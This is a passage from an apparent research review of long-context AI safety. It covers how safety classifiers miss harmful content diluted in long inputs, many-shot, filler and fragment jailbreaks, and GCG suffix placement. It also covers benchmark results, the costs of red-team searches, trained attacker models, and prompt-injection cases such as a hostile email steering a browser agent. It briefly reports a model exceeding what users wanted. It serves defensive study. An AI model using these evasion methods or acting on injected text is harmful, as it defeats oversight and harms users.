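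The researchers also added comments assuring an AI reviewer that the code was safe. When these made up less than 1% of a file, average detection was 53%, compared with 67% without them. File size could help explain this gap too, because comments take up a smaller share of a large file and the models did badly on large files anyway.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review and choosing which code to keep when a file is too long. Known library code would be a good candidate for removal. Removing such text reduces dilution without requiring a model that handles long inputs better, but it works only where software can reliably recognise the harmless part. Software can do this more easily for a standard code library than for an email or a novel.

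### Inspection in pieces

A more general remedy is to divide the input into pieces, classify each separately and flag the whole input if any piece is unsafe. A harmful passage that makes up 0.3% of a long document may make up 20% of one piece.

The table shows how this affected the six classifiers on inputs of 32,768 words. The F1 score, here out of 100, combines the share of harmful inputs that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

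| Size of piece | Number of pieces | F1 score | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 1 | 40 | 16% |
| 512 words | 64 | 78 | 35% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78 | 45% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77 | 58% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76 | 75% |

The method nearly doubled the F1 score. Chen and colleagues then built a version that checks the whole input first. If the verdict is "safe", it checks the input again in pieces, with the piece size chosen according to the input's length. This version raised average detection from 74% to 100% on the many-shot prompts and from 65% to 81% on prompts from Shah's filler attack. Classifiers that already worked well on long inputs barely improved.

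The extra computation is manageable, as the classifier processed 2.9 times as many tokens at 32,768 words as in a single check. False alarms are a bigger problem, because each extra piece is another chance to set one off. The results for 512-word pieces imply that, at the longest lengths tested, each added piece set off an alarm about 0.24% of the time. At that rate, a harmless input of a million tokens, or about 1,460 pieces, would set off an alarm about 98% of the time. This estimate assumes that pieces behave independently and goes far beyond the lengths tested, so it indicates only the rough scale of the problem.

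Much of this doesn't show in the F1 score because 58% of the test inputs were harmful. In ordinary use, nearly all inputs are harmless, so users would notice the false alarms far more. Some of the harmless passages came from benchmarks of text designed to look harmful, which raises the false-alarm rate. But the team also removed suspicious passages from the filler, and real documents aren't cleaned this way.

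Kasundra and colleagues also had to split inputs into pieces to test Llama Prompt Guard 2, because its window is only 512 tokens. On public benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 17% of the inputs that contained no attack. On records of agents at work, which were up to 32,000 tokens long, it wrongly flagged 71% of those without an attack and caught 75% of the attacks. The two sets differ in content as well as length, but whatever the cause, a classifier with those results would be of little use for blocking agents' inputs. A service could instead have a better model check the flagged inputs more closely.

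The LongGuard team also tried sharpening the attention of the selective heads by dividing their relevance scores by a number below one, which widens the gaps between scores. Dividing by 0.5 turns an advantage of 5 into 10, which would be enough in the attention-share formula to offset a hundredfold increase in filler. Sharpening improved results by an average of 13 points across five tests, compared with 22 for inspection in pieces. It raised false alarms on the main test from 17% to 22%, while inspection in pieces raised them to 29%. However, sharpening requires access to the classifier's internals, so a customer who rents a closed classifier can't use it.

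### Harm that exists only in the combination

Checking an input piece by piece can catch harmful content only if at least one piece looks harmful by itself. Only about half of the fragment sets that Fu and colleagues built contained a piece that even hinted at harm. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Overflow* that a classifier judging pieces separately can miss harm that exists only in the whole.

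Ronchetti found the same limitation in a task with no attacker, using kNNGuard to check whether an answer agreed with its source passage. With longer reference examples, the detector scored 0.607 on inputs over 1,000 tokens. Reading the internal state at intervals, which had helped a lot with harmful content, lowered the score to 0.562. The answer came at the end of the input, so the earlier readings included no answer to compare with the passage.

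Anthropic's successor to *Constitutional Classifiers* uses an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the model's output together with the conversation that led to it, even while the model is still writing. An answer in coded language may look harmless alone, but the earlier messages can show what the code stands for. The researchers designed the classifier partly for attacks in which the model reconstructs a harmful request from pieces.

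A classifier that reads the whole conversation can again miss harmful content diluted by the harmless text around it. A service can check each input whole and then in pieces, as the LongGuard team did. But if a harmful goal is scattered through 500,000 tokens, both checks can miss it, because each piece may look harmless and the goal may be too diluted in the full text.

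## Why attacks tuned on short prompts miss failures

Most safety tests use short prompts, and many of the failures described so far would not have appeared in them. There is a general argument that this is no accident:

1. People who look for attacks keep the ones that work on the prompts they try, which are usually short.
2. The attacks that work best on short prompts may not be the ones that work best on long prompts.
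3. Developers then build defences against the attacks that people have found.
4. A good score on short prompts therefore says little about how safe a model is with long ones.

The first two steps have decent support. The third is only partly right, because some defences also work against longer attacks than developers built them for. The fourth is too strong. In the best comparison available, short-prompt scores predicted the long-prompt ranking of commercial models quite well but barely predicted the ranking of open models.

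### What a search on short prompts throws away

Searches for attacks use short prompts partly because long ones take more computation. A well-known automated attack, *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), looks for a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that makes a model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request by agreeing. It uses the model's internals to decide which tokens to swap, then tries the candidates and keeps the best. Anil and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds with 512 candidates in each, which makes at least 256,000 trials. That many trials would take about 13 million tokens with 50-token prompts, and about 26 billion with 100,000-token prompts. Reusing the computation for unchanged text would cut the second figure a lot, but the short search would still take far less computation.

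Such a search can miss the many-shot attack, for example. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers in the tests by Anil's team.

| Type of request | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | 205 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0% | 0% | 14% | 39% |
| Deceptive | 0.4% | 6% | 37% | 73% |
| Discriminatory | 0.4% | 2% | 33% | 68% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0% | 0.4% | 31% | 57% |

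With four examples, the attack worked at most once in about 250 attempts. Anyone comparing attacks at that length would have dropped it.

Searches can also fit an attack too closely to the model they use. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) found that strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used in the search, while strings of 5 to 20 tokens worked better when the team moved them to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since a longer string gives the search more room to exploit quirks of one model. This result concerns a change of model, not input length, but the problem is similar.

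### A suffix that lost most of its effect

Anil's team also found an attack that worked well on short prompts but much less well on long ones. They used GCG to optimise a 20-token *suffix*, a string placed after a harmful request, on 25 requests and two safety-trained models. To combine it with the many-shot attack, they added the suffix to the question in every example and to the final request. They measured the probability of harmful answers to AdvBench requests in prompts with up to about 60 examples.

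The suffix greatly raised that probability when the prompt had no examples, but its effect was much smaller in long prompts. The ordinary-language jailbreak that the team also combined with the examples helped at every length.

The team suspects that the suffix depends on its position. The search always placed it after a single short request, so it may have adapted to that spot. The suffix may also have had less to add because the examples raise the probability of a harmful answer by themselves, and repeating it dozens of times may have changed its effect.

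In a follow-up, the team optimised a new suffix on a prompt that already contained ten examples and added it only to the final request. Its effectiveness did not depend strongly on the number of examples, from none to about 30. This fits the argument, since the suffix tuned on a longer prompt held up better across lengths. But the team changed both the length of the prompt used for tuning and the placement of the suffix, so the first suffix may have become less effective because it was repeated. Even the longer prompt was short by current standards, since ten examples of the usual size come to about 2,700 tokens.

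### Moving the string

Newer tests have varied where optimised strings are placed, but only within short prompts. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) optimised strings for either the beginning or the end of 100 AdvBench requests, using five open models with about 7 billion parameters, then tried each string in both places.

The better position depended on the model. Strings optimised for the beginning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B (60%, compared with 45% for the end), while strings optimised for the end worked better on Mistral-7B (94%, compared with 71% for the beginning).

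The effect was largest when strings optimised on one model were tried on another. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B worked on Vicuna-7B for 24% of the requests when placed at the end, but for 73% when success at either the beginning or the end counted. Two positions give the attacker two tries, which would raise the success rate anyway. But for 49% of the requests, the string must have worked only at the beginning, so it worked there at least twice as often as at the end, where it was designed to go. Moving an attack can therefore strengthen it as well as weaken it, and a test that fixes the position can miss either change.

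*SlotGCG* (2026) compared more positions and found that, in 50 prompts, the end was never the best place for the string. Some of the moves in these tests were no longer than a sentence. If moves that short can change the result, moving the string by thousands of tokens probably would too, but none of the tests tried it.

### Defences that fit the attacks people found

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives a small example of the third step. The team ran GCG against a 1.4-billion-parameter model that classifies film reviews, placing ten adversarial tokens at different points in the review. The defence acts on the last part of the input, where the model computes its classification.

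| Position of the hostile tokens | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 26% | 24% |
| 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% |
| End | 97% | 26% |

The defence helped more against the attack at the end than against the one slightly earlier, so the end was no longer the most effective position. A team that kept testing only the end would report a success rate of 26%, when an attacker could get 34% by moving the string. The gap is modest, and the task was sorting film reviews, which is very different from refusing harmful requests.

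However, there is also good evidence that training on short attacks can help models resist longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse requests with GCG suffixes. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Training on shorter suffixes is also faster. For Vicuna-7B, it took 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20 hours with 50-token ones.

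The team also worked out how the protection should change with length. In a simplified mathematical model, the bound on the error under attack depends on

√M_test / M_train

where M_train is the length of the suffixes in training and M_test the length of the attacker's. Quadrupling the attacker's suffix therefore requires only a doubling of the training suffix. For GCG attacks on the real models, this ratio correlated strongly with the attack success rate.

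The formula suggests that training on short attacks could protect a model against much longer ones, but the experiments stopped at 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens against an attack of 120 gives a ratio of about 0.55, and training on fewer than 600 would give the same ratio against an attack of 100,000. However, the theory assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the rest of the prompt. It also describes strings in which the attacker optimises every token, so a longer string gives the search more freedom. Filler and lists of examples are quite different. A longer list of examples gives the model more to learn from, and in tests by Anil's team, training on short many-shot attacks only delayed the longer ones.

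Training on suffixes helped less reliably against other kinds of attack. Fu, Ding and colleagues tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. Training on suffixes of at least 20 tokens stopped one of them. The success rate of the other, a rewriting attack called PAIR, fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% on Vicuna-7B, and training on longer suffixes did not lower it further.

### Whether short-prompt safety predicts long-prompt safety

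The fourth step is a claim about scores, and Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested it fairly directly with their *LongSafety* benchmark, which shares its name with the training set by Huang's team. It contains 1,543 cases, each with a text from the internet and an instruction that invites an unsafe answer about it. The texts average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. The cases cover seven categories of harm:

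- toxic content
- biased opinions
- physical and mental harm
- illegal activities
- unethical activities
- privacy and property
- sensitive topics such as politics and religion

The six tasks are answering questions, generating text, brainstorming, summarising, rewriting and role-play. Paid workers found the texts by searching for safety keywords and wrote three instructions for each. The team kept the instruction most likely to cause trouble. The benchmark includes no many-shot prompts or other elaborate attacks, so it mainly tests how models handle risky requests about documents.

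Lu's team gave 16 models each instruction twice, once before the text and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. They also gave the models each instruction without the text. The judge combined three roles played by GPT-4o mini and was right on 92% of a hand-made test set of 500 answers.

All 16 models scored lower with the long texts, by 12 to 61 percentage points. Only two, both from the Claude 3.5 series, scored above 55%. Models did best at answering questions, where the average safety rate was 46%, and stayed below 30% on generating, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting. A test made up only of questions would have overstated the models' safety.

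Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a model has two chances to fail in the long version and only one in the short version. If a model answers safely with probability p and the text makes no difference, the chance of two safe answers is p² when the answers are independent. The chance is higher when the same cases tend to fail both times, which is likely. The last column of the table shows p² for nine of the models.

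| Model | Instruction alone | With the text | Two independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 48% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 52% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 19% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 13% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 26% | 31% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | 20% | 20% |

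Of the 16 models, all but Mixtral scored below p², so the stricter rule cannot explain their whole drop. It could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, but less than a third for the small Qwen and Llama models.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models that are very safe on short prompts are not necessarily very safe on long ones, but their figures differ sharply between closed and open models. For the eight closed models, the short-prompt and long-prompt safety rankings are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is about 0.1 for the eight open models and about 0.7 across all 16. These numbers are rough with so few models, but short-prompt scores clearly gave some information about long-prompt safety. They were least reliable for small open models. Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer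 than the 70-billion-parameter version on short prompts but was less safe on long ones.

A high score on the short test also does little to predict how far the score will drop when the texts are added. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were less than six points apart on the instructions alone and 29 points apart with the texts. A buyer might use the short test to rank commercial models roughly correctly and still badly misjudge the risk.

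Length doesn't fully explain the drop either. Lu's team paired 400 of the instructions with random words, an unrelated text or the original text, all of the same length. The four models in this test were least safe with the original text and about equally safe with the other two. The team then varied the amount of text for 200 instructions, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. For those two models, a test with a one-page document would have found most of the drop in safety.

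### How short the standard tests are

AdvBench requests are usually one sentence long. Lu and colleagues write that existing safety benchmarks typically use a single query of at most hundreds of words, and HarmBench broadly fits that description. The table compares test lengths with the 922,000 tokens that GPT-6 Astra accepts as input.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Share of Astra's maximum input |
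|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and HarmBench requests | Typically under 1,000 | About 0.1% or less |
| Lu and colleagues, average | 7,200 | 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, cut-off | 32,000 | 3.5% |
| Fu and colleagues, longest | 64,000 | 7% |
| Anil and colleagues, longest | Nearly 70,000 | 8% |

Other researchers have tested longer prompts, but of the safety tests in the earlier sections, only a single run by Hadeliya's team, at 800,000 tokens, came close to filling a modern context window.

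Researchers still use the short benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) sends all 520 requests in AdvBench and the 313 in StrongREJECT, another collection, word for word as single messages. The paper uses AdvBench to measure whether a model complies with a plain harmful request, and single messages are a sensible way to do that. This becomes a problem only when someone treats the score as a measure of general safety.

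### Longer versions of old attacks, or new attacks

A red team can test long inputs by lengthening the attacks it already has. This is easy to automate, and the results at different lengths are easy to compare because the harmful request stays the same. It can also work very well. The many-shot attack was a longer version of a few-shot attack that earlier researchers had tried. Adding text to plain requests also exposed the weakness in Gemini 3 Flash, which looked perfectly safe when the same requests had no added text.

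But padding the old test would have missed the failure that Fu and colleagues found with scattered requests, because most models still handled explicit requests safely at 64,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 100% on the padded test. On scattered requests, it scored 81% with no added text and 52% at 64,000 tokens, so finding the full size of the problem took both a new attack and a long input.

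Padding can also mislead when the old attack is an optimised string. If a suffix stops working in a longer prompt, the model may be safer at that length, or the suffix may no longer suit the text around it. In their follow-up, Anil's team suggest repeating the search at the new length before drawing a conclusion. This takes a lot of compute, but a few repeats on a small set of requests would show whether the padded results overstate the model's safety.

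### The case for short tests

Short tests are cheap enough that any sensible programme would keep them. A full-length input to GPT-6 Astra costs about $18, so sending 520 requests once at that length would cost about $9,400. Without padding, the input for all 520 would cost less than a dollar. If all the long prompts began with the same filler, caching could cut the cost to around $1,000, but only for attacks that put the request last.

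Short tests also find failures, including some that researchers have blamed on length. For example, most of the drop in safety on scattered requests appeared with no added text. A failure that shows up in a short prompt is easier to study and fix, and the fix may also help with longer versions, as the training on 20-token suffixes did.

Tests on short prompts may also overstate a model's risk. Some models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly become harder to attack as prompts grow. A model may also lose track of a long input and become unable to do anything harmful with it. This second kind of safety is accidental, and a developer could remove it by improving how the model reads long inputs, without changing the safety training.

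The weakest point of the argument is the age and size of the models tested. The suffix result dates from 2024, the tests of position used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all 16 models in the LongSafety benchmark are now out of date. In that benchmark, scores on short prompts best predicted scores on long ones for the commercial models. Fu's results on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer, but they come from an attack that also works on short prompts.

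A more direct test would run the same search for attacks on prompts of 1,000 tokens and on prompts of 500,000, with the same number of trials, and then test the successful attacks from each search at both lengths. If the search on short prompts found nearly every attack that worked at 500,000 tokens, red teams could save a lot of money by searching only on short prompts. No one seems to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.

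## How red teams can search for new long-context attacks

No one has published a systematic search for attacks on 500,000-token prompts, probably partly because each try is expensive. A long input also gives the attacker more things to vary, and a failure that appears after hundreds of steps is hard to trace to its cause. Even so, automated searches have found serious failures that human testers and fixed tests had missed, mostly in agents that read hostile text.

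### The price of a try

At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, a 1,000-token prompt costs $0.002 and a 500,000-token prompt costs $1. If an attack works once in 100 tries, a team needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Those tries cost $0.60 with the short prompt and $300 with the long one.

Besides the wording, the team can vary the length of the input, the position of the hostile text, the order of the parts, the number of repetitions, the channel (such as a user's message, a web page or stored memory) and the point in a task when the text arrives. Five options for each of these six variables make 15,625 combinations. Trying each combination once on 100 harmful requests would cost about $3,100 at 1,000 tokens per try and about $1.6 million at 500,000. No team would do that, so it needs a search method largely to decide which combinations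 to skip.

Red teams may be able to safely leave some choices out of the search, such as the order of examples. *PANDAS* reports a preliminary test on two small models that shuffled the examples in many-shot prompts. Most of the successful prompts still worked, and the failed ones still failed. Leaving out order would cut the hypothetical search to a fifth of its size. But ignoring order wouldn't be safe for an attack like Crescendo, in which each message builds on the one before.

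### How caching may bias the tests

A transformer computes its internal state for each token from that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the service can compute that part once, store the result and reuse it, which is called *prompt caching*. The new prompt must match the stored beginning exactly, because changing a word alters the state of every token after it.

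Suppose a team places 100 short requests, one at a time, in the same 500,000 tokens of filler, and reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, as it does for GPT-6 Astra.

| Place of the request | Text the service can reuse | Cost of 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nearly all | $11 |
| Middle | About half | $55 |
| Beginning | None | $100 |

For the same money, the team can run about nine times as many tests with the request at the end as at the beginning. But the filler attack by Shah and colleagues was weakest on Llama-3.1-8B when the request was at the end. If red teams choose the cheaper position, they will test most heavily where this attack is least likely to work. This is an inference from how caching works, and no one seems to have surveyed where red teams put their requests.

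The bias is smaller when a team wants many answers to each prompt, because exact repeats of a prompt can reuse the whole input wherever the request appears in it. With ten answers to each of the 100 requests, the input costs about $190 when the requests come early in the prompt and $101 when they come late.

Caching also makes it more attractive to search through a model's answers instead of its prompts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as an addition to prompt search, focusing on answers that are likely to depart from refusal and that differ in meaning. The paper warns that simple mass sampling takes too much compute to repeat at every stage of training. However, once a long prompt is cached, each extra answer takes little compute compared with the first.

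Testing agents creates a similar bias in timing. If hostile text arrives at step 290 of a 300-step job, a team can save the run at that point and replay only the last ten steps for each new version of the text. If it arrives at step 10, the team has to run another 290 steps for each version. The attacks that take the fewest steps to test are therefore those that arrive late and act at once. These tests would miss most of the harm from planted memories that take effect in a later session.

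### Tracing a late failure

Suppose an agent sends private data to a stranger at step 280. The cause might be a web page it read at step 12, a summary at step 150 that dropped a rule, or the length of the history itself. The log records what happened and when, but not which of these caused the leak.

A team can investigate a failure by replaying the run with one item removed or restored. In *Governance Decay*, for example, Chen put the missing rule back into a summary, and GLM-5.1 stopped breaking it. A team could narrow 280 steps down to one in about eight rounds by removing half of the suspect material each time. An agent may act differently each time it runs, so each round needs several replays. The method also fails if the attack needs several pieces of text together, because removing any one of them stops the attack.

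Not knowing what caused a failure can also lead to a bad fix. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that a single score for a failed run doesn't identify the tokens responsible. Agents trained on such scores can learn to give up, or to refuse the user, whenever outside material looks suspicious.

### Five ways to search

| Method | What guides the next try | Main cost | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
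| Tuning a known attack | How often each setting works | Dozens of settings, each tested on many requests | New kinds of attack |
| Attacker models | The target's actions and whether the attack worked | Many runs of the target, plus any training | Attacks unlike those in its training or instructions |
| Automated auditors | A judge's verdict on each reply | Long runs of several models | Behaviour that the simulation doesn't reproduce |
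| Human experts | Their own reading of the replies | Skilled time | Rare failures that need many tries |
| Internal measurements | Probabilities or scores inside the model | Access to the model | Failures that the chosen score doesn't reflect |

### Tuning a known attack

*PANDAS* improves the many-shot attack by changing the mix of subjects in its examples, which cover 12 subjects such as misinformation and privacy. It searches for a better mix with Bayesian optimisation, which tries one mix, records how often the attack works, and uses all the results so far to choose the next. Each search takes 50 steps, and the first five are random.

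On Llama-3.1-8B with 64 examples, tuning the mix raised the success rate on AdvBench from 45% to 53%. Two further changes to the invented conversation raised it to 74%. An attack counted as successful if any of three tries worked. The paper doesn't mention holding out requests for a final test, so the tuned mix may be partly overfitted to the requests used in the search.

This kind of search is fairly cheap. If each step tested 40 requests with prompts of 17,000 tokens, 50 steps would cost about $68 at the assumed price. With 500,000-token prompts, the same 50 steps would cost $2,000. Caching would save little, because each new mix changes the text near the start of the prompt.

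Testing with the stronger attack also showed that some defences work only on short prompts. On a set of 50 requests, a system-prompt reminder to follow the safety rules cut the attack's success rate from 18% to 4% with eight examples. With 128 examples, the rate was 62% without the reminder and 70% with it. A defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt cut the rate to zero with eight examples, but with 128 the rate was again 70%.

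### Attacker models

An attacker model can write its own attacks instead of adjusting existing ones. Jiang and colleagues used several models to attack agents. A planner broke the harmful task into steps, an attacker wrote the hostile text and revised it after the agent responded, and a judge decided whether the task was complete. For tool chains, a verifier first ran the planned calls to check that they worked, so the team didn't waste long runs on impossible plans.

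An attacker can also reuse what it learned from earlier targets. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects successful strategies in a library and applies them to new models without further training. On one set of prompt-injection tests, with about ten queries per test case, it succeeded 76% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62% against GPT-5.1 and 43% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If ten queries were also enough with 500,000-token inputs, each case would cost about $10.

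Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the attacker's weights to make successful kinds of attack more likely. In *PISmith* (2026), the attacker receives a reward of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. Training compares several attacks on the same case, so it learns nothing from a group in which all succeed or all fail. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows why this is a problem against strong models. If each of K attacks succeeds with probability s, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

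1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight attacks in a group, that chance is 83% when s is 20%, but only 0.8% when s is 0.1%. When s is 0.1%, training needs about 125 groups, or 1,000 attacks, to get one useful group. At the assumed price, those attacks cost $2 with 1,000-token prompts and $1,000 with 500,000-token prompts.

*Climbing the Hill* proposes a *curriculum*, in which the attacker starts on easier problems. A red team could start with weaker targets or with shorter inputs. Shorter inputs would save the most money, but they might lead the attacker towards methods that work mainly on short inputs, so weaker targets with long inputs are probably the better choice.

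### OpenAI's trained attacker

A search for attacks improves faster when each attempt gives more information than whether it succeeded. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. GPT-Red can test a draft attack, read the target's full run, revise the attack and try again. It often also receives the target's token probabilities and the judges' verdicts.

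The team tested this arrangement with an untrained attacker model, comparing revised attacks with independent ones. For the same number of queries, revised attacks succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with more queries. The target had no record of the earlier tries, so the advantage came from the attacker adapting to the target's replies. This partly answers a question left open by the studies of multi-turn attacks, since adapting can help more than extra independent tries even when the target has no record of the conversation.

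Training used *self-play*, in which the defending models learn to resist while the attacker learns to beat them. When Wallace's team used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. *PIPETTE* addresses the same problem by adding a reward for variety, while *AutoPI* (2026) guides its attacker with a list of different techniques.

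GPT-Red searches only part of the space of long-context attacks. It usually attacks at a position the team chose in advance, and it can change one tool result or a limited set of files. It also had less training on multi-turn attacks. Wallace and colleagues don't report how its success changes with the length of the target's context. To search for long-context attacks, a red team would have to vary the context length and the attack's position and timing, or let the attacker choose them.

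### Failures that other tests had missed

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the clearest long-horizon example. It describes an earlier trained attacker that targeted Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can act for the user. The attacker used a simulator to see how the agent would respond to each draft attack, and it found attacks that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one attack, a hostile email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

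Some of the strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. However, the post gives no success rates. The harmful task that followed the attack was long, but the post doesn't show that a long history before the attack made the agent more vulnerable.

Evidence also suggests that fixed tests can stop revealing weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-5.5 on a test of known attacks delivered through connected apps. Yet GPT-Red could reliably break OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the perfect score clearly didn't mean the model was safe from new attacks.

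One new class of attack, which OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", imitates the target model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The training helped less with types of attack and task that OpenAI had left out entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. A developer therefore has to keep searching for new attacks even after a successful fix.

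OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for *universal jailbreaks*, which work unchanged on many harmful requests. That is about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on cybersecurity tasks that took hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced the model's ability. The jailbreak succeeded against the safeguards 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them.

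This is a better measure than a non-refusal rate because the attacker has to finish the task. It also covers runs long enough for a safeguard to fail at any of hundreds of points. But the final result of zero applies only to that one jailbreak.

### Automated auditors and replayed conversations

An *automated auditor* is a model that simulates the user in a long conversation, and sometimes the tools, while a judge looks for failures. OpenAI uses simulated users to test its models on mental health, self-harm and emotional dependence. The conversation changes with the model's answers, and the judge checks every reply, not just the last. OpenAI says this has let it improve safety in areas where models already scored near the maximum on its earlier tests.

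A long audit gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of replies, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of at least one false report. An attacker that searches for high scores may also find weaknesses in the judge instead of the model. OpenAI similarly notes that a large attack budget in its multi-turn jailbreak test requires both the model and the grader to withstand attack in every scenario. People therefore need to check the most important failures, preferably by reading the full conversation.

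Real conversations can give red teams more natural histories than invented ones. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this and had the new model write its own version of the last reply. It did the same with records of coding agents used by its staff, using a model to simulate the tools. When a judge had to pick the real coding run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

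The replays showed that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about being graded or monitored far less often in replays than in some artificial tests. A red team could turn these replays into a search for attacks by inserting hostile text into the histories. That would be more realistic than surrounding the text with encyclopaedia articles, though the team would have to protect the users' privacy.

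### What human experts add

Human testers work slowly, especially on long inputs. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 26 hours to read 500,000 tokens. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that manual testing covers only a small part of the possible prompts and is hard to reproduce.

In OpenAI's copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Much of the difference may come from repeated access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks.

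The scenarios were also fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. This matters for long-context attacks because the attacker makes several choices besides the wording. GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance, so an expert can suggest an unusual way to get an attack into the context and have it try hundreds of variations.

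### Internal measurements as an early signal

A red team could guide its search with log-probabilities, which can show a many-shot attack's progress before it works. It could also use the margins that Chen and colleagues measured in safety classifiers. Suppose a classifier's margin on a harmful passage is 2.0 at 1,000 tokens, 1.5 at 2,000 and 1.0 at 4,000. The verdict is still "unsafe" each time, but if the margin keeps falling by 0.5 with each doubling of length, the verdict will change at about 16,000 tokens. The team can then spend its money on longer tests around that length.

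These figures are invented, and no one seems to have tested margins as a guide for finding new attacks. A trend on short inputs may also stop or reverse on longer ones. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that a rising log-probability doesn't always lead to a successful attack.

The results of a search also depend on the signal it uses. One search that *PANDAS* used for comparison swapped examples and kept the changes that made a common opening word of refusals less likely. With 128 examples, this search and a change to the prompt's format raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 60%, but left it at 8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen often answered a related harmless question instead of refusing a harmful request, so a lower probability of refusal was a poor indicator of whether it would do harm.

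## How to plan attack coverage

*Attack coverage* is the part of all possible attacks that a test programme has tried. No team can try every attack, because even a coarse plan for long inputs soon reaches hundreds of combinations. Software testers have faced the same problem for decades, and one of their methods can cut the work of a first pass by more than 90%. The team can then use the results to decide where to search more closely.

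### From the product to a list of factors

The plan starts with the product, because the attacks that matter depend on who can write to the model's context. A support chatbot that accepts 32,000 tokens and stores nothing doesn't need tests for planted memories. A coding agent that works for hours, summarises its history and keeps notes needs tests for hostile users, documents that contain attacks, and planted memories.

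Real use should also guide which lengths to test. OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect the kinds and lengths of runs that occur in deployment. This is good advice for testing hostile web pages, whose authors can't choose how long an agent has been working when it opens them. It works less well for jailbreaks, because a user can make a prompt as long as the product allows, even if ordinary customers rarely do. A plan therefore needs both typical lengths and the longest ones.

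The team then lists the *factors*, meaning the things that can vary between attacks, and chooses a few *levels* for each.

| Factor | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | Many-shot, filler, fragment, multi-turn, indirect injection, memory poisoning | 6 |
| Input length in tokens | 1,000; 8,000; 32,000; 128,000; 512,000 | 5 |
| Position of the hostile text | Start, middle, end | 3 |
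| Filler | Related prose, unrelated prose, code | 3 |
| Channel | User's message, tool result | 2 |

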